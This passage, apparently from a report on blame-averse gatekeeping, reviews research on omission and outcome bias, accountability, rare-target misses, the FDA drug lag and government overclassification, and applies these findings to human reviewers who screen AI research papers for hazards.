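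Participants gave much more extreme answers when Ritov and Baron let them write in any number. If the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, 40 participants said on average that they would vaccinate only if the disease killed more than 2,584. If the vaccine killed 1,000, the average was 10,693. These answers imply weights of about 258 and 11. With a weight of 11 the reviewer would block the 50 riskiest papers, and with a weight of 258 she would block all 200. A few very high answers can raise an average a lot, so the larger weight is probably unreliable. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb questioned whether the vaccination studies had found a general bias. Jamison and colleagues describe the criticism that balancing small probabilities is complicated and that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test.

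Missing information also made people less willing to act. Ritov and Baron told participants that only 100 in 10,000 children were vulnerable to the vaccine's side effects, and that no available test could identify them. The overall risk was the same, but the average risk that participants would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when they also learned that a chemical in the body made those children vulnerable. Similar information about vulnerability to the disease had no reliable effect. Similarly, a reviewer might worry more about not knowing how criminals could use a paper than about not knowing whom it would help.

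This evidence predicts too much blocking only if blocking counts as doing nothing. At a company where papers go out unless someone objects, a reviewer who does nothing has approved the paper, so omission bias would favour approval. The reviewer's job also matters. Ritov and Baron note that people in positions of responsibility sometimes show the opposite bias, and the 2022 meta-analysis found some indication that a person's role changes the effect. People expect a safety reviewer to intervene, so they may judge her more harshly for letting a danger pass than they would a bystander.

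### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. It can lead people to blame a reviewer for a harmful release even if approving it was the best decision at the time.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chooses heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings, seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions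 higher when the outcome was good.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read about only one outcome. Participants rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded than when the patient died, by 1.10 standard deviations if a physician had made the decision and 0.77 if the patient had. The physician and the patient got almost the same rating after a success. After a death, the physician's decision averaged 0.45, which is still slightly correct, and the patient's averaged 0.90. Participants were therefore harder on someone who had taken a risk on another person's behalf, as a reviewer does.

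Most of Aiyer's participants, unlike the original students, thought that outcomes should count. Among the 44 who thought they should not, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations. Professional managers might be less biased than either group, as Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias.

Managers can reasonably give outcomes some weight. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They ruled this out in their experiment by stating the risks, but no manager has a reliable figure for the chance that a paper will help criminals. In the 200-paper laboratory, the chance of at least one harmful release is 24% with a perfect reviewer and 44% with a reviewer who approves everything unread. Suppose a manager thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be either kind and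 then learns that a paper she approved has done harm. The chance that she approves everything unread rises from 50% to 65%, but if he dismisses her, there is still about a one in three chance that he has dismissed a perfect reviewer.

People also judge a decision by what the rejected option would have produced, if they find out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. Raising the prize that the person won improved the rating by an average of 9.9 points. When the person had chosen the safer option, learning that the gamble would have paid nothing, rather than paid out, improved the rating by 5.0 points. The sums of money were the same in both comparisons, so the result of the rejected option counted about half as much as the result of the chosen one.

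Baron and Hershey used gambles because in medicine people usually don't know what the other choice would have led to. The same is true when a paper is blocked. A company could reduce the blame asymmetry by finding out what its blocked papers would have done, but these results suggest that people would still care less about the good a paper might have done than about harm that actually happened.

### Answering for the procedure or for the result

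Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision maker would later learn the outcome. They attributed this to regret. A reviewer might therefore block more papers simply because she expects to hear about any harm they cause, even if no one would blame her for it.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements to someone else. They concluded that people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their judgements towards it, while people who have already made up their minds look for reasons to defend themselves. People are most likely to think carefully and question their own views when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to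 a well-informed person whose views they don't know. A reviewer whose manager has already praised the paper is therefore in a poor position to think clearly about it.

The effects of accountability also depend on what people have to justify. Under outcome accountability, a reviewer answers for what happened after she cleared or blocked the paper. Under procedure accountability, she answers for how she decided, including what she read, whom she asked and how she weighed the risks. Lerner and Tetlock found that procedure accountability was more likely to produce careful, even-handed thinking, while outcome accountability was more likely to make people defensive and lead them to stick with earlier choices.

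Another advantage of procedure accountability in hazard review is that a manager can examine the reviewer's recorded reasons for blocking a paper as easily as her reasons for approving one. The procedure could still fail if managers check only that she filled in the forms, and no procedure will help a reviewer who doesn't know enough about attackers to estimate the risk.

Having to explain a decision can also make people more cautious. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, asked participants to act as drug regulators considering a medicine that would help some patients and kill others. Participants were less willing to accept those deaths from a new drug than from one already on sale, and the difference grew when they expected to justify their decision. They were volunteers playing a role, but they faced the same kind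 of choice as a hazard reviewer.

### Professionals who admit to protecting themselves

Surveys can reach people whose careers are actually at risk. Artinger and colleagues (2019), in *C.Y.A.*, asked managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another because it protects them better if something goes wrong. The managers said a substantial share of their most important decisions were defensive. The true share could be higher, because people don't like admitting this. The managers may also have misremembered their motives, recalling an honest compromise as a defensive decision or the reverse.

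Defensive decisions can mean doing more than necessary as well as refusing to act. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common. Nearly all said they sometimes practised defensive medicine. Many ordered scans and referrals that their patients didn't need, and a large minority had stopped performing risky procedures or avoided difficult patients.

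A patient can sue over a missed diagnosis or a failed operation, so a doctor can protect herself by ordering more tests or by doing fewer operations. For a hazard reviewer, the equivalent of an unnecessary test would be asking for another expert's opinion or a lawyer's signature. Such requests delay papers but aren't included in counts of blocked papers.

The doctors had a reason to exaggerate, because they were paying high insurance premiums and many wanted the law changed. Their answers are good evidence that they felt pressure to protect themselves, but weaker evidence of how many tests were unnecessary. Also, a patient can identify and sue her doctor, while the victims of a harmful paper may never learn that a reviewer was involved.

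### Missing what rarely appears

Research on blame mostly predicts overblocking, but research on rare targets suggests that reviewers will miss real hazards. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble checking luggage. The volunteers found nearly all the tools when they appeared often but missed a far larger share when they were rare, a pattern called the rare-target effect. The volunteers had got used to answering that nothing was there.

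Some of the misses may have been slips of the hand. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. But Wolfe and colleagues later found that it persisted in harder searches, and that people had become less willing to say that a target was present. A reviewer writing a recommendation has plenty of time to correct a slip, so this reluctance to report a target is more worrying in her case.

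A small calculation shows why people might change in this way and how blame could push them back. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 papers are dangerous, and a reviewer rates how dangerous each paper seems. Her ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless papers and 2 for dangerous ones. She stops any paper rated above a cut-off. If she thinks missing a dangerous paper is r times as bad as stopping a harmless one, her best cut-off is 1 + ½ ln(199/r), where 199 is the number of harmless papers for each dangerous one.

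| How she weighs a miss against a false alarm | Cut-off | Dangerous papers stopped, out of 5 | Harmless papers stopped, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 3.65 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 99 times as bad (the harm to the public) | 1.35 | 3.7 | 88 |
| 891 times as bad (Ruth's expected blame) | 0.25 | 4.8 | 399 |

A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible therefore stops almost nothing, while Ruth, the blame-averse reviewer from the last section, stops 40% of the harmless papers. The rarity of hazards raises the cut-off for stopping a paper and blame lowers it, so a company could have both problems and see a block rate that looks reasonable. But the two effects don't reliably cancel out, because blame affects a reviewer only if she thinks a harmful release could be traced to her, and she may stop thinking about that when hazards are rare.

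Trained professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test mammograms to the normal workload of radiologists who screen for breast cancer, where very few women have the disease. The radiologists missed more of the cancers than when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in newly trained airport security screeners. However, Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied how often abnormalities appeared in chest images and found no significant effect on how accurately trained readers interpreted them. Their readers knew they were taking part in a study, which may have kept them alert. The mammogram study avoided this problem by hiding its test images in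 ordinary work, and a company could hide test cases among its papers in the same way.

A radiologist looks briefly at an image for a tumour that is either there or not, whereas a hazard reviewer may have two weeks to decide how strangers will use a method. Even then, two competent experts could disagree about the answer. The part of her work most like a visual search is a quick first pass, such as the one Wasil and colleagues propose. Hazards are rarest at that stage, and a reviewer who exempts a paper has little reason to expect to hear about it again.

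Blame probably matters more after someone has raised a concern. If the reviewer then clears the paper and it does harm, investigators will find a written warning that she overruled. She could therefore miss dangerous papers before anyone raises a concern and block harmless ones afterward.

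## Observational evidence from drug regulators

Drug regulators make real decisions of the kind that the experiments simulated. When a company applies to sell a new medicine, officials whose careers depend on their judgement decide whether the evidence is good enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision. Since the early 1970s, critics have argued that the FDA holds back useful medicines because its officials fear blame for harmful ones. Much of their evidence concerns the drug lag, the delay between a medicine's availability in one country and its approval in another.

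### Britain and the United States after 1962

Around 1960, women who took the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy gave birth to babies with severe deformities. Nearly all of these babies were born in Europe, because the FDA had not approved the drug. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compares the new drugs that reached each country from 1962 to 1971. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) gives the counts for 180 drugs. A "drug-year" in the table is one year in which patients could get a drug in only one of the two countries.

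| | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries by 1971, but in one of them first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold in only one country by 1971 | 77 | 21 |
| Total drug-years of extra access | 376 | 127 |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. The gap lasted well beyond Wardell's decade. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, counted 114 drugs that reached Britain first and 41 that reached the United States first.

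These counts don't show who caused the delay, since a company may apply later in one country than in another. GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, found in 1980 that 13 of 14 important drugs had gone on sale abroad before they did in the United States. It held both the FDA and the drug industry responsible for the long approval times.

Counting drugs also gives a small variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Wardell and Lasagna addressed this by describing individual drugs. British doctors used propranolol, the first widely sold beta-blocker (a drug that reduces the heart's workload), for angina and high blood pressure. The FDA approved it three years after Britain did, but only for a few less common conditions. It approved the drug for angina in 1973 and still hadn't approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. The United States was the 56th country to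 get cromolyn, a new kind of asthma drug, and the 51st to get rifampin for tuberculosis.

Wardell also surveyed doctors in Rochester, New York, about twelve drugs, most of them sold only abroad. The average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them. Only 6 of 45 specialists in the relevant field had heard of salbutamol, an asthma drug, and only 7 of 33 had heard of co-trimoxazole, which British specialists rated as their first choice for a serious kidney infection. Respondents who knew what was distinctive about a drug usually wanted it. The survey covered one city, but it is the most direct evidence that needless delay goes unnoticed, since patients can't complain about missing a drug that their own specialists have never heard of.

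### Counting the deaths from delay

Critics of the FDA often estimate how many deaths the lag caused, as Wardell and Lasagna did for sleeping pills. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, kill easily in overdose, and the newer benzodiazepines are much safer. Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill five years before the United States did. American poison centres recorded 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in two years, which Wardell and Lasagna scaled up to at least 3,700 over five years. In New Zealand, one of the new pills had a third of the market by 1971. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that an earlier launch in America could have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,200, and wrote that such deaths had "so far gone unremarked".

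The last step is weak because it assumes that the people who switched pills would otherwise have been as likely to die as those who didn't. If American doctors had mostly switched their careful patients, the new pill would have saved far fewer lives. New Zealand's officials had also urged doctors to switch, so approval alone might not have been enough. However, poison centres missed many deaths, which makes the estimate too low.

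The most quoted figure is Wardell's estimate that the late arrival of the beta-blocker alprenolol caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), call this plausible, but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and say they know of nobody who has confirmed or refuted the figure.

An estimate like this multiplies several uncertain quantities. Suppose a million people have a heart condition, half of them would take the new drug, and it would cut their yearly risk of death by 2 percentage points. Each year of delay then means 10,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. If only a quarter would take it and it cuts the risk by 1 point, the figure is 2,500. The new drug should also be compared with what patients took in the meantime. Propranolol was already on sale in America, and doctors could legally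 prescribe it for angina before the FDA approved that use, although Wardell and Lasagna warn that this would have weakened a doctor's defence against a malpractice suit.

Population-wide death rates don't settle the matter either. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979) complains that the FDA approved none of the new blood-pressure drugs that appeared in Britain between 1963 and 1973. But it partly credits a national education campaign for the later fall in American stroke deaths, so the fall can't be used to measure what the drugs would have done.

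According to Wardell and Lasagna, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that a hypothetical two-year delay to the drugs that transformed tuberculosis treatment would have led to 13,000 additional deaths and cost $2 billion. His estimate shows how much harm a regulator could do by holding back an exceptional drug, but it doesn't measure how often regulators do so.

### Was the 1962 law worth it?

In his main study, published in 1973, Peltzman examined whether the 1962 law had helped patients. He used the years before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, then compared this with the much smaller number they did introduce. Wardell and Lasagna report his conclusion that the law had made drugs more expensive without adding much to their benefits.

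The FDA and others replied that researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Peltzman's defenders pointed out that the rate of new drugs in America fell from a little under half the worldwide rate to little more than a fifth. A worldwide shortage of ideas wouldn't explain why one country did so much worse than the rest.

A harder objection to answer is that comparing the years before and after 1962 can't separate the effect of the new law from the effect of thalidomide. The disaster frightened companies, doctors and patients at the same time, and would probably have made companies more careful without any law. Peltzman also judged what drugs were worth by what people were willing to pay for them, which is a poor guide when neither patients nor doctors can easily tell whether a drug works.

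Thalidomide is also the best argument for delay. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data until reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe, and President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962. She is a rare example of a gatekeeper who won public credit for blocking something, because the harm in countries that had approved the drug showed what she had prevented. Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new requirements of 1962 wouldn't have prevented a similar tragedy, which is a fair criticism of the law but doesn't make Kelsey's caution less valuable.

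Wardell's comparison starts just after thalidomide, so it leaves out the greatest benefit Americans ever got from slow drug approval. If a permissive country has a disaster on that scale once every 30 years on average, it has about a 70% chance of getting through a given decade without one. In such a decade, its policy will look better than the cautious country's.

Wardell and Lasagna found little harm from Britain's faster approvals in the years they studied. They identified three products approved in Britain but not in America that British authorities later withdrew or restricted because of side effects. They judged the total harm small compared with the harm from older drugs. They gave much of the credit to Britain's system for monitoring drugs after approval, which was much better than America's. Even that system reacted slowly when asthma deaths rose in the 1960s, apparently from overuse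 of inhalers. An Australian warning had come three years earlier. Wardell and Lasagna argued that the inhalers did not contain a new drug, so a stricter approval process wouldn't have caught the problem.

### What officials say about blame

The drug lag could exist without fear of blame, because the 1962 law demands more proof, which takes time to gather. Critics who attribute the delay to fear of blame rely mainly on what officials have said. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional investigation of a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count. He was well placed to know this, but he may not have been impartial, since he was a target of that criticism.

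*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* adds detail to Henry Miller's insulin story, which Malladi also used. The supervisor who feared looking hasty agreed that the evidence was compelling, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied, so the supervisor's refusal can't have lasted long. Meanwhile, diabetics could use animal insulin. The story is good evidence that the supervisor worried about blame, but it gives little reason to think patients suffered as a result.

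Miller contrasts this with the FDA's approval of a swine flu vaccine in 1976. The vaccine worked but temporarily paralysed a small number of people, and he describes how the press and Congress punish officials for that sort of mistake.

Most of the people who make this argument want the FDA to have less power. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published Wardell and Lasagna's book, and Miller's story appears alongside an argument for loosening the agency's control over new drugs. Their politics don't make Wardell's counts wrong, and government auditors found much the same lag. But critics of regulation had a reason to prefer high estimates of deaths and to attribute delays to reviewers' fear of blame.

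Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, express the same complaint as a weight. Someone who counts a death caused by a drug as 1.5 times as bad as a death the drug could have prevented would barely accept a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10%. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think both deaths should count equally, and that the FDA gives much more weight to those a drug causes. The students in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment used a weight of about 1.8. Nobody has measured the FDA's weight, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that outsiders can't readily observe how the agency balances the two kinds of death.

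### When delay became visible

If officials delay drugs because nobody notices the victims of delay, they should speed up when those victims draw attention. On 11 October 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA. Two weeks later, the FDA announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call this the most dramatic example of patients influencing the agency. But two weeks is a short time to write new rules, so the FDA had probably started work before the protest. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also note that the reforms of this period sped up the process without changing the general tests for safety and effectiveness.

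People with AIDS were unusual among the victims of delay because they knew they were ill, knew companies were developing drugs, and had organized. The patients of the Rochester doctors had none of these advantages.

In 1992, Congress made delay easier to measure with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay a fee with each application, and the FDA agreed to use the money to hire 600 more examiners. It also promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications (those for major advances) within 6. The FDA estimated that a company could earn an average of $10 million for each extra month its drug was on the market, so the fees were cheap by comparison.

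Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median time to approval fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for priority drugs. The share of new American drugs whose first approval worldwide was in the United States rose from 28% before the act to 50% after a further reform in 1997. Downing and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the United States no longer had a clear lag in approvals on average.

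Fear of blame probably does not explain the whole drug lag. An official who approved a harmful drug in 2003 could expect much the same treatment from the press and Congress as in 1991, yet reviews took about half as long. A shortage of staff probably caused much of the old delay. Fear may still have mattered, because the deadlines also gave officials a reason to fear being late. The FDA now had to report each late decision as a failure, even if nobody could name a patient harmed by the delay.

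### Approvals close to the deadline

Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the company later withdrew it or the FDA later required a black-box warning, its most severe printed warning. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved close to a deadline and 3% of the others.

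The FDA disputed this immediately. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug evaluations, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. The agency also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records lacked many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the corrected results, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

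These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result a good deal. By a rough calculation, the difference is 10 percentage points, give or take 8, so it is unlikely to be pure chance but could be much smaller or larger.

Besides haste and chance, the difficulty of the cases could explain a higher rate of problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. Reviewers may finish easy cases early and argue over the worrying ones until the last week, which would produce this pattern even if the deadline had no effect on anyone's judgement. Carpenter and colleagues can't rule this out completely by comparing approvals.

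The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing a drug, so if haste does lead to bad approvals, something else must make refusal harder than approval when time is short. Refusal is harder because the FDA needs reasons that will hold up in an argument with a company losing $10 million a month, whereas an approval usually goes undisputed. This is Prendergast's problem of one-sided complaints under a deadline.

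### Companies choose what to submit

Companies decide which drugs to submit and when, so the drugs an official reviews are not a random sample of the drugs that companies develop. Carpenter and Ting modeled this decision. In their model, a company knows a little more than the regulator about how good its drug is. It can run a test whose result everyone sees, apply for approval, or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the company, which would be willing to sell a mediocre drug.

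Suppose a drug's quality is the chance that a test of it succeeds. Three companies in ten have a promising drug with an expected quality of 30%, and the rest have a weak one with 20%. Each estimate carries as much weight as ten earlier tests. The regulator wants an expected quality of at least 32%. One successful test raises the estimate to 36% for a promising drug, which is good enough, and to 27% for a weak one, which isn't. After two successes, even a weak drug reaches 33%.

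A company with a promising drug should apply after one success. A company with a weak drug may then apply too, hoping its drug will pass for a better one. If every weak company applied, the average quality of the applications would be about 31%, and the regulator would refuse them all. If none did, she would approve every application, so the weak companies would all want to apply. In the model's equilibrium, weak companies apply 59% of the time, which brings the average quality to exactly 32%, where the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing.

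How often she refuses depends on the company's costs, measured on the same scale as quality. If applying costs 0.1 and a test costs 0.003, she refuses 41% of applications, which is just enough to make companies with weak drugs indifferent between applying and testing again. About half of the applications are for weak drugs. She can't tell which ones, so she refuses 41% of the promising drugs and approves 59% of the weak ones, even though nobody blames her for either mistake.

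Raising the cost of applying to 0.12 lowers the regulator's refusal rate to 36%. Weak companies are less tempted to apply, so she needs fewer refusals to deter them, and in equilibrium more weak drugs get through. If tests are cheap, a weak company is willing to test again, so she can be more lenient with companies that apply early. If tests are expensive, she takes a long series of tests as a sign that the company is confident, which benefits some weak drugs.

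Larger companies can test more cheaply. Carpenter and Ting therefore predicted that among big companies, bad approvals would rise with company size for drugs with short development times and fall with size for drugs with long ones. They tested this on two sets of FDA approvals. For 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985, they measured bad approvals by the length of the serious changes the FDA later made to the drug's label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether another developed country had withdrawn the drug (6.1% of drugs) or whether it had reached fewer than five such countries (2.9%).

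The results for long development supported the model in both datasets. Bad approvals were rarer for larger companies. For short development the effect had the expected sign, but it was statistically significant only in some groups, one with just 18 drugs. Later label changes also overstate the number of errors, since half of the 196 drugs had them, and many warn about side effects that nobody could have discovered before approval.

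Carpenter and Ting did not test their model's predictions about wrong refusals. They explain that most drugs approved abroad eventually get American approval, and that nobody can know which drugs every country wrongly refused. Even for medicines, which leave more records than almost anything else officials regulate, researchers can measure a needless refusal only as a delay in approval.

Faster reviews after 1992 were associated with fewer bad approvals, which seems to contradict the study of deadlines. The association was statistically significant for only one of the two measures used, and other improvements after 1992, such as better ways of detecting side effects, could explain it. Both findings could also be true if more staff improved the average review while the last weeks before a deadline remained risky.

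### How much proof to ask for

Researchers can ask whether the standard of proof for drugs is right without knowing officials' motives. American drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what the figure should be for different diseases. The economist Alex Tabarrok described an early version of this work, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, which promotes free markets.

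Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on deaths and disability from each disease to estimate the harm of rejecting a drug that works, and data on the harm done by medical treatment to estimate the harm of approving one that doesn't. They then calculated the trial size and standard of proof that would minimize expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone whose disease has spread, the best standard gave a useless drug a 27.9% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, it gave only a 1.2% chance, stricter than the usual 2.5%. Tabarrok reports that where the two researchers found the FDA too lenient, the errors were much smaller than where they found it too strict.

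As a simplified example of what these percentages imply, suppose half the drugs that reach a final trial work, and the trial is large enough to pass 80% of the working drugs at the usual 2.5% standard. That standard is then best only if approving a useless drug is about 5 times as bad as rejecting a working one. A standard of 27.9% would be best if rejecting a working drug were about 10 times as bad as approving a useless one, and 1.2% if approving a useless drug were about 11 times as bad. The real calculation also adjusts the size of the trial, so these ratios are only a guide. Even so, they show that a single standard for all diseases must be wrong for some of them, regardless of who sets it or what their incentives are.

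Tabarrok thinks the calculation is still too favorable to the FDA. A strict standard requires larger trials, which cost more, so it also discourages companies from developing drugs. He adds that people keep studying a drug after the FDA approves it, and can discover a mistake, but usually stop studying a drug the FDA rejects.

Correction can be slow, though, and patients can be harmed in the meantime. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that of 548 drugs the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 received a black-box warning after approval and companies withdrew 16. In 2004 Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist estimated that since 1999 it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 more deaths than similar drugs would have.

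Viscusi and Zeckhauser make a related argument for trying uncertain drugs. Suppose a patient needs treatment in two periods. An old drug works half the time, and a new one might work anywhere from never to always, with every rate equally likely. If she tries the new drug and switches back when it fails, she can expect 1.08 healthy periods instead of 1. She gains because she learns from a success that the new drug is probably good, while after a failure she loses only one period. The gain is bigger for a regulator, who can use the first patients' results to help all later patients. In both cases, the gain depends entirely on being able to stop using the new drug if it fails.

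### What carries over to AI reviewers

A company can release a blocked paper later but can't take back a published one, so Tabarrok's asymmetry is reversed for hazard reviewers. But the record of drug regulation suggests that in practice a block will last unless someone has a duty or a reason to look at the paper again.

The drug lag became a public issue because Wardell could compare the drugs on sale in Britain with those on sale in the United States. The nearest equivalent in AI research occurs when a rival laboratory publishes a result that a company blocked, which lets the company compare dates. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because most companies don't announce what they block. If nobody else publishes the result, its loss is as hard to detect as the loss of a drug that every country wrongly refused.

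A hazard reviewer also has much less evidence than the FDA, which usually has trials on hundreds or thousands of patients and can get reports from hospitals after approval. The calculation for pancreatic cancer depends on a count of deaths, and nobody has a similar count for papers on chatbot security.

Drug companies have money, lawyers and a right to apply again, so they fight refusals harder than most authors, who work for the same employer as the reviewer, could. An author who expects a block may still respond like the companies Carpenter and Ting describe, by holding the paper back or by submitting it before anyone has tested how dangerous the method is. A reviewer who sees only what authors submit would not know about either.

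In 2025 the FDA began to publish its complete response letters, which tell a company why the agency won't approve an application as it stands. It started with letters about drugs that it had later approved, and then said it would release new letters soon after sending them. Before this, companies largely decided how much the public learned about a refusal. The published letters leave out trade secrets, but they let outside experts see what the agency objected to, which exposes officials to criticism for being too strict. An AI company could not safely copy this practice in full, because an explanation of how criminals might use a paper can be as dangerous as the paper.

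## Records of secrecy officers, ethics boards and dual-use biology reviewers

Officials who keep government documents secret can't fully explain their refusals either. They have to judge a text by imagining what people would do with it, usually without trial results, as do the ethics boards that review research on people and the scientists who advise on publishing dangerous biology.

### Why American officials keep too much secret

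A presidential order lets US officials classify information if its release could damage national security. A small number of officials decide which information is secret, and everyone else with a clearance must carry that marking into any new document that uses the information. Officials overclassify when they mark information that doesn't meet the standard.

In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) blamed overclassification on lopsided incentives. They wrote for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against excessive government secrecy. An official who lets sensitive information out can face prosecution, dismissal and public condemnation. Presidents since Nixon have threatened penalties for classifying too much, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job, or the power to classify, for it. A Defense Department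 committee had noticed the same imbalance in 1956.

The council of federal inspectors general, who are the government's internal watchdogs, summarised reviews of 13 agencies from 2013 and 2016 (CIGIE 2019). No inspector general reported in either year that an agency had punished anyone for a bad classification decision or rewarded anyone for a good one, although a law allowed the rewards.

Officials also classify documents for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much fear of blame contributes. One former Reagan official thought protecting bureaucratic turf explained as much as 90% of classification. Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general had tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that classifiers worry mainly about embarrassment. A general told one expert that he read only documents marked Top Secret, so anyone who wanted the general's attention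 had a reason to use that marking. The presidential order on classification forbids officials to classify documents to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. But Goitein and Shapiro point out that nobody enforces the ban, and an official can nearly always think of some security reason to classify.

Sometimes nobody decides how a document should be marked. CIGIE describes an Energy Department email system that gave every message its highest available marking, whatever the content. At the Defense Department in 2013, inspectors found errors in every email that staff had marked with an automated tool, often because the sender had accepted the default. Goitein and Shapiro write that an official can classify a document in seconds but has to read it properly before deciding to leave it unclassified. Ruth, the blame-averse reviewer in the theoretical models, blocked papers without reading them for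 the same reason.

### How much is too much

Insiders' estimates of overclassification are high. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Reagan, thought that only 10% of classification protected real secrets. *Managing Sensitive Information* (GAO, 2006) includes a former Pentagon official's estimate that half of the department's information may be overclassified. Her figure covered documents marked Top Secret that should have been Secret, which the public couldn't have read either way.

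Inspectors who checked samples of documents found much less. These are some of the results that CIGIE collected:

| Agency and year | Documents checked | Classified too highly or needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 | 23, including other kinds of misclassification |
| State, 2013 | 34 | 1 |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | 0 |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 | At most 17 |

Inspectors at Energy found up to 17 documents marked too high and none marked too low.

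The gap between insiders and inspectors probably exists because they ask different questions. *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the Pentagon's inspectors for examining how officials classified documents while largely ignoring what they classified and why. The inspectors had no accepted definition of overclassification to apply. During the Second World War, the Navy classified a report on shark attacks and kept it secret until 1958, although newspapers had already covered several of the attacks. If a rule had required secrecy for all such reports, an inspector checking for compliance would have approved the classification.

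Error rates are a poor guide for the same reason. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, found errors in 34% of the 161 documents its inspectors examined (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). The most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't affect whether the document needed to be secret.

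### What the appeals panel releases

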